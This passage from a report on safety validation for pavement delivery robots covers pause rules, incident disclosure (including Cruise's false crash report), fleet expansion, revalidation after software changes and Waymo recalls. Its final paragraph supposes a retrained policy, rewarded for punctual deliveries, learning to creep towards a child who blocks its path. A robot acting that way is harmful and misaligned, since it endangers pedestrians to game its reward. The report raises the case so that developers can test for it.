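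Suppose the pilot has 30 interventions and one actual contact. The makers replay the interventions with two kinds of simulated pedestrian:

| Interventions | Chance of contact if pedestrians try to avoid the robot | Chance of contact if pedestrians keep walking |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0% | 5% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| Expected contacts prevented | 2.0 | 5.2 |

If nobody had intervened, the robots would have touched about three people if pedestrians try to avoid them, or six if they don't, including the actual contact. Over 2,500 trips, that is 1.2 or 2.5 contacts per 1,000. The robots would meet the threshold of 2 only if pedestrians try to avoid them, and more replays would not show whether they do. Salako and Muhammad warn about this dependence on the model. The makers should report both figures and check the method on close encounters in which nobody intervened, where they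 know what happened.

To predict its collision rate, Waymo also combines collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service with simulations of what might have happened instead. It then considers how confident it can be in the difference between that rate and the human benchmark.

Actual contacts are the fairer measure if remote assistants will always be part of the service, but the makers need the replays if they hope to reduce the number of assistants later.

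### When the pilot pauses or stops

If the robots really touch one person per 1,000 trips, the makers can expect half a contact in the first 500. The chance of three or more is:

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 1.4%

Three contacts would therefore be strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, and the makers should pause the pilot as soon as the third one happens. If that is on trip 180, they already know that the first 500 trips will include at least three.

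As in the closed trials, the makers need to correct for repeated checks. If they applied the same rule separately to each of the five blocks of 500 trips, a robot that performed exactly as predicted would have a 7% chance of triggering a pause. They can lower this to 4.4% by instead counting contacts from the start of the pilot. They would then pause at the third contact if it came within 500 trips, the fourth within 1,000, the fifth within 1,500, the sixth within 2,000 or the seventh within 2,500.

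| True contacts per 1,000 trips | Chance of a pause within 500 trips | Chance of a pause within 2,500 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as predicted | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 8% | 34% |
| 5 | 46% | Over 96% |
| 10 | 88% | Over 99% |

The rule is good at catching a robot that is five or ten times worse than predicted, but it usually misses one that is twice as bad. A stricter rule would catch more of these but also raise more false alarms. There is a good case for accepting the extra false alarms, since each one means the makers lose a few days of deliveries, while a missed problem can injure a passer-by.

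Any serious injury stops the whole pilot at once, whatever the contact count. So does a single contact that reveals a dangerous fault, such as the robot driving at a wheelchair user who is in plain view. The pilot resumes only when someone outside the operating team agrees that the makers have found the cause and dealt with it.

The makers must be able to halt the pilot within minutes. Under LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), the city of Los Angeles can end a company's permit at any time, and the company then has ten business days to remove its robots. That may be reasonable for winding up a business, but the makers need a command that takes every robot out of service immediately, and they should test it before launch. A robot halfway across a road should finish crossing before it parks, but one that has just touched someone should stay where it is.

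### People who did not volunteer

Passers-by can't give informed consent to each encounter, so the makers owe them other protections. Before the pilot, the makers should tell residents when and where the robots will run, and how to complain. They also need to contact local disability groups directly and give a phone number that a person answers, because a printed code on the robot's lid is little use to a blind pedestrian.

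In Chicago's pilot, incident counts differed widely depending on who collected the reports. Coco and Serve, the two companies in the pilot, reported only a handful of safety incidents in 2025 across nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. But by 8 December, a residents' petition to pause the programme had gathered more than 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

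These numbers measure different things. The permit requires the companies to report injuries, while the most common theme in the petition's reports was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of the pavement or a crossing. This affected people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, among others. The petition's reports are not a random sample, because a petition attracts people who already dislike the robots. Still, a record limited to injuries would miss a wheelchair user who had to turn back, which is one of the harms a pavement pilot most needs to measure. Popular Science reports that Chicago has since added a category for delivery robots to 311, its non-emergency service line. The city now has a record that neither the companies nor the petitioners control.

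Independent records also matter when people disagree about what happened. One Chicago resident said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him. If the city had received the full recording that day, it could have checked both accounts.

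Safety equipment can cause injuries too. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he stumbled over a delivery robot as he turned a corner and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. The robot's makers should add the flag to the hazard list.

Liability is simpler to settle for property damage than for injuries. In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each shattered a Chicago bus shelter within a few days of each other, and the city said the companies were responsible for the repair costs. An injured person may find it much harder to prove which part of a robot failed, so the makers should carry liability insurance and pay medical bills up to a fixed amount without requiring proof of fault.

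### How Cruise failed to disclose an incident

According to prosecutors cited in Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report about driverless car* (2024), a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman on 2 October 2023 after a hit-and-run driver knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped but didn't detect that she was underneath, and it dragged her when it tried to pull over.

Another driver had caused the first impact, so a report that ended there would have made the robotaxi's involvement look mainly like bad luck. The dragging was much more damaging for Cruise because the robotaxi's own software started it. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

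A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to rely on a video of the crash, rather than describe it themselves, in meetings with officials. Internet problems may have prevented some officials from seeing the whole video, and the staff didn't point out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports. Prosecutors deferred the case under the three-year agreement, and the head of their criminal division said companies like Cruise "must be fully truthful in their reports to their regulators" (Claims Journal,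 2024). Officials gave Cruise credit for a prompt internal investigation (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

The delivery robot's makers can guard against a similar failure by automatically sending the city the complete recording of any contact, before anyone in the company writes a summary. The recording should continue until staff have dealt with the robot, because a clip that ended at the first impact would have left out the worst part of the Cruise crash.

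### What recent pilots have disclosed

| Service | Who controls the robot | Limits made public | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco and Serve delivery robots, Chicago | Human pilots can guide Coco's robots; Serve's routinely drive themselves | 5 mph; ends in May 2027 unless the council acts | Mileage and reported incidents for 2025 |
| Evri two-legged courier, Barnsley | Evri says it will support human couriers | Trial in one town | None at its launch in September 2026 |
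| Tau humanoid cleaner, San Francisco | A remote operator with help from AI | Open to 1,000 households | Journalists' accounts of individual visits |
| Waymo robotaxis, several US cities | The car, with remote assistance | Types of approval criteria, but not the targets | Mileage and crash rates by severity |

Waymo discloses by far the most about results, and outsiders have used its incident reports to check its record. But none of these companies appears to have published a contact or crash rate at which it would pause its service. Without one, the public can't tell whether two broken bus shelters in a week is more than the companies expected. Chicago's mayor said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what needs to improve. Daniel La Spata, a city alderman, took the crashes as further evidence that the robots struggle to operate safely in Chicago.

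Coco said its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Most of those miles must have been outside Chicago, since the two companies together covered fewer than 30,000 there in 2025. Human pilots may also have driven many of them. Even if all the miles are counted, one crash in a million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 4.7 crashes per million miles.

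Evri's trial with the Japanese company Refined Robotics is the first of a two-legged delivery robot in Europe, according to TechRadar's *Evri trials the UK's first two-legged robot courier*. The robot can climb stairs and avoid obstacles, but legs complicate emergency stops because a robot that balances actively may fall when it loses power. Anyone running such a pilot should count falls separately and find out how far the robot's body reaches when it falls.

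Local governments have begun to write their own rules. In August 2026, San Mateo County, California, approved a resolution to regulate commercial humanoids, with requirements including permits and an emergency kill switch, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). A month later, its supervisors voted 4–0 to advance a permit system for businesses that use certain battery-powered autonomous robots in the county's unincorporated areas. Businesses would have to disclose safety information and submit plans for workers the robots might displace, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). France instead classes delivery robots as light motor vehicles under a ministerial order of August 2026, which lets manufacturers seek type approval to use them on roads, according to Loupia's *Les robots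 de livraison autonomes vont bientôt pouvoir circuler sur les routes* (2026).

Residents can also influence how far a pilot spreads. About 100 delivery robots were operating in Chicago in early 2026, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). After a public meeting and a survey, Alderman La Spata refused to let them expand further in the 1st Ward.

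### What justifies expansion

Some evidence can only come from operating among the public, so *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) proposes basing the decision to deploy on test results, sound engineering, feedback from service and a good safety culture.

A way to calculate how quickly a fleet may grow comes from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Suppose the makers are 80% confident that the robot has no design fault that could seriously injure someone, and one robot completes a month without doing so. For the other 20%, the calculation assumes the most misleading kind of fault, which in this case has a 61% chance of staying hidden for a month. The clean month lowers the probability of such a fault from 20% to:

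0.20 × 0.61 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.61) = 13%

If present, the fault would have a 1 − 0.61³ = 77% chance of injuring someone over the next three robot-months. The overall risk of injury is 13% × 77%, or about 10%. One robot-month without an injury therefore supports about 90% confidence that the next three will also be injury-free.

Bishop and colleagues apply this to a test fleet that grows from one car to three and then nine over three months. If there are no accidents, the fleet accumulates 13 car-months of safe operation, which supports another 39. Nine cars would use that up in 4.3 months, and a larger fleet would do so sooner.

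The catch is how confident the makers have to be at the start:

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence needed for 90% confidence of no injury | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

A 10% chance of a serious injury is a high risk to impose on people on a pavement. To be 99% confident that the robot can repeat just the amount of operation it has already completed without seriously injuring anyone, the makers need to be 96% sure that it has no faults that could cause such an injury.

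Philip Koopman objects in his blog Safe Autonomy that expanding because there have been no mishaps exposes the public to undue risk, even if developers start from a belief that the system is probably perfect. He suggests building on the safety case instead. He seems right about the developers' initial confidence, because a pilot without mishaps can't show that a starting figure of 80% or 96% was justified. Bishop and colleagues accept that their method doesn't "create evidence out of thin air". Their calculation is most useful as a limit on expansion, after the safety case has given developers independent reasons for their confidence.

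It also helps to agree on the evidence for each step before the work begins. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes a German research project that did this for four driverless prototypes. The team divided the work into five stages, from manual driving at about 5 km/h to a public demonstration on a test track, and decided early which documents each stage would require. An outside certification agency recommended for or against each release, and a committee made the decision. When a prototype fell behind, the team could trace the delay to a specific piece of missing evidence.

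Before the delivery robot's pilot expands, its 2,500 trips should have passed without a serious injury, the contact count should have stayed within the pause rule, and the makers should have replayed every intervention, answered every complaint and updated the safety case. They could then allow another 2,500 trips with one change, such as a few more robots or a higher speed. If they changed both and contacts rose, they wouldn't know which change was responsible. The robot would need more supervised trips before operating in rain, because the pilot wouldn't have tested it on wet paving.

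## Revalidating after the robot or its surroundings change

During the pilot, the delivery robot often hesitated at dropped kerbs, so its makers retrained the policy on the pilot recordings to produce release 4.3. Release 4.3 crosses kerbs well in simulation, but the closed trials, the supervised trips and the pilot all tested release 4.2. The makers have to work out how much of the evidence from those tests still applies to the new release.

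### Why evidence belongs to one version in one place

A fix for how the robot handles kerbs can also change how it behaves in crowds or near wheelchairs, because the policy uses many of the same parameters in all three situations.

Waymo introduced a fault this way in 2025. Its cars already had a feature that stops them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and the feature made them drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault caused no collisions.

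Evidence can also stop applying when the cars go somewhere new. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The recall that followed, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers systems dating back to March 2022, so a single bad update probably wasn't the cause. Years of driving on city streets had provided little evidence about how the cars would handle construction zones at freeway speed.

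Waymo's approvals reflect both problems. Favarò and colleagues explain that each approval covers a specific combination of hardware, software, vehicle and use, for a specific deployment. The company still uses data from earlier releases if it considers their behaviour relevant to the new one. That is sensible, but relevance is hard to judge in advance. An engineer could easily have assumed that the old school-bus results would still hold with a new prediction method.

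Good records make it easier to find the results that a change affects. If the delivery robot's makers replace the camera software, they could search records like those of Ortega and colleagues for every result that depended on the old version. Ortega and colleagues warn that some settings, such as default values, are easy to leave out. An update that changes a default could then invalidate old results without anyone noticing.

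### A routine for each change

The makers start by classifying the change:

| Change | What the makers rerun | Where they restart |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the customer app | Nothing on the robot | Nowhere |
| Retrained policy | Every scenario family | Simulation |
| New camera or tyres | Paired trials, then every family that depends on the part | Simulator checks |
| Top speed raised to 1.5 metres per second | Braking, contact force and all conflicts with people | Closed trials |
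| Rain | Braking, sensing and crossings on wet paving | Closed trials |
| A second district | Families that differ there, such as tram stops | Supervised trips |

Someone outside the development team should classify each change, because the developers will be tempted to call it minor. Retraining a policy is never a minor change, even if it fixes only a small fault.

Next, the makers run a fixed regression set, the same scenarios for every release, and compare the results case by case. Here is an invented result:

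| Family | Cases | Failures, release 4.2 | Failures, release 4.3 | Fixed | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 1,000 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Crowd | 900 | 25 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Wheelchair user | 100 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 15 |

Release 4.3 fails a third less often overall, but its failure rate with wheelchair users has risen from 1% to 13%. All 12 wheelchair-user cases whose outcome changed went from success to failure. If the two releases were equally good with these users, that would happen only once in 4,096 such tests. The makers can't release a robot with these results, though they should rerun each changed case several times to confirm them.

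Like a held-out set, a regression set becomes less informative with use, because developers tend to keep versions that did well on it by luck. They therefore also run each release on a fresh held-out set. A single gap between the two scores could be chance, but if the regression score keeps rising from release to release while the scores on fresh sets stay flat, the developers are adapting the robot to the regression set.

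Once a corrected release has passed both sets, the makers decide which gate it must go through again. For a retrained policy, they might repeat the closed trials for the families where its behaviour has changed most, plus a random sample of the others. A few hundred supervised trips would follow. Then one of the four pilot robots could switch to the new release while the other three stay on the old one, so the makers can compare the two on the same streets in the same weather.

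### Robots that keep learning in service

So far, the makers have kept the delivery robot's policy frozen between releases, but some robots could keep learning as they work. If each of ten robots updated its own policy every night, a 13-week pilot would involve 910 different policies. The makers couldn't run 1,818 closed trials on each, so they would have to validate something that stays the same across updates.

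The makers could validate fixed limits around the policy. For example, a simple program with no learned parts could cap the speed at 1 metre per second and brake for any solid object close ahead. To test this program, they would replace the learned policy with one that drives straight at the dummy. If the robot still stops in time, the makers have evidence that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. They would need to repeat the test with several such policies, including ones that reverse or turn on the spot. The limits would not prevent every kind of harm. For example, a robot that stops across a dropped kerb can block a wheelchair user.

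The makers can also validate the update procedure, the automatic tests that each new policy must pass before a robot may use it. They could feed it 60 deliberately damaged policies, such as one trained without any wheelchair users. If the procedure rejects all 60, they can be 95% confident that it lets through no more than about 5% of such policies. Suppose one update in 20 is that bad, and the whole fleet shares one update a week. The expected number of bad updates that get through in a year is at most:

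52 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.13

If ten robots learn separately, the number rises to 1.3. These figures cover only the kinds of damage that the makers thought of.

For robots on a public pavement, it seems much safer to collect the fleet's experience, train one policy centrally, test it and freeze it. The robots would improve more slowly, but their makers would know which policy they were running.

### Permission for changes

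California's 2026 rules require a company with a deployment permit to get an amended one before making any of seven changes: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, different days or hours, a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher, or the removal of a restriction such as "no fog". For each amendment, the California DMV requires an updated safety case and more test miles, with a minimum of 25,000 for most vehicles, 10,000 for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy ones. The law firm Covington advises companies to allow time for these steps when they plan changes.

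Retraining is not on the list of changes that require an amended permit. A company can replace its entire driving policy without an amendment, as long as it changes nothing that is on the list, but it needs one to start running on Sundays. The rules would also require an amendment for a move onto freeways, but wouldn't have required one for a new prediction method like the one behind the school-bus fault. The list is practical because an agency can easily check which days a car operates but would struggle to assess every software release.

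The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with retraining more directly. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

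An earlier version of the guidance, from the FDA (2024), describes the tests in more detail. The maker compares each new version with both the last version and the original, which helps to catch small losses that add up over many updates. It keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. If a new version misses a criterion that the maker set in advance, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may test again only if the cause of the failure has nothing to do with the plan. That is fair if a scanner was broken, but a careless company could use the exception to repeat tests until one passes.

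FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the maker to retrain it to run faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. After retraining, the system processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the maker can release it without a new application. The maker also wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, but has to apply again because the plan doesn't cover that change.

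A similar plan for the delivery robot could allow retraining on recordings from the same district, with the same sensors and speed limit, if performance doesn't drop by more than a set amount in any scenario family. A higher speed limit would need a new decision. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous ones, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them.

Testers can reuse stored scans to check medical imaging software because the software's output does not change the scan. Stored recordings are not enough for testing a robot, because its actions change what it sees next and how people react. An approved plan for a robot would therefore also have to cover the simulator and the physical trials.

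### When a safety fix has to wait

Every day spent on revalidation is another day on which the robots run with the old fault. Waymo's school-bus recall gives an idea of the times involved:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known case |
| 30 October | Decision to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 November | Rollout of the tested fix begins |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix |

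The decision came 38 days after the first case, but finishing the testing and starting the rollout took only six more days. Detecting the fault sooner would have saved more time than reducing the testing. Waymo's cars received 12 citations for this fault over about seven weeks. At that rate, four more weeks of testing would have led to about seven more citations.

A quick fix may also be incomplete. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed at least five more violations after Waymo had told it about a fix. Some of these may have happened before the fix reached every car, or had a different cause.

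The freeway problem was harder to fix. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and began to return them with new software on 25 June, but at least eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, and within days three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). California then barred the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). To have such a restriction lifted, a company must send the state data on how it has dealt with the problem.

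These cases suggest that developers should restrict the robot first and repair it afterwards. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). A restriction needs much less testing than new software because it keeps the robot in conditions its developers have already tested.

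The delivery robot's makers could agree in advance on a fast process for urgent fixes. They would restrict the robot immediately, run the affected family of tests and the whole regression set overnight, and release the fix to one robot at a time. They would keep the restriction until the slower tests were complete. An urgent fix should contain no other improvements, since each could introduce a new fault.

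### When the street changes

The pilot took place in dry summer weather. Even with the same software, wet autumn leaves could halve the robot's grip, doubling its braking distance at 1 metre per second from 25 to 50 cm. Streets change too, for example when the council moves a bus stop.

People may also learn to exploit the robot's caution. Once children discover that it stops whenever someone steps in front of it, they may start blocking its way for fun. The simulated pedestrians would then no longer behave like the real ones.

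Contacts are too rare to reveal such changes quickly. At one contact per 1,000 trips and 200 trips a week, the makers would see one about every five weeks. The pilot's pause rule would usually miss a doubling, so they should also monitor more common events:

| Change | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wet leaves | Longer stopping distance in a daily brake test | Suspend trips on affected streets and test on leaves |
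| Moved bus stop | More conflicts that fit no scenario family | Add a family and test it |
| Children stepping out for fun | More forced stops on a few streets | Change the route and update the simulated pedestrians |

Suppose people normally force the robots to stop on 4% of trips, or about 8 times a week. The makers could investigate any week with 16 or more forced stops. If nothing had changed and the stops were independent, they would have a false alarm about once every two years. If the rate doubled, they would have a 53% chance of noticing in the first week and a 78% chance within two.

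An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. Retraining straight away could make the robot less safe. If the developers reward the policy for punctual deliveries and train it on trips interrupted by children, it may learn to edge forward until the children move. The developers should test each release in a scenario where a child steps out and refuses to move, and reject any release that creeps towards the child.
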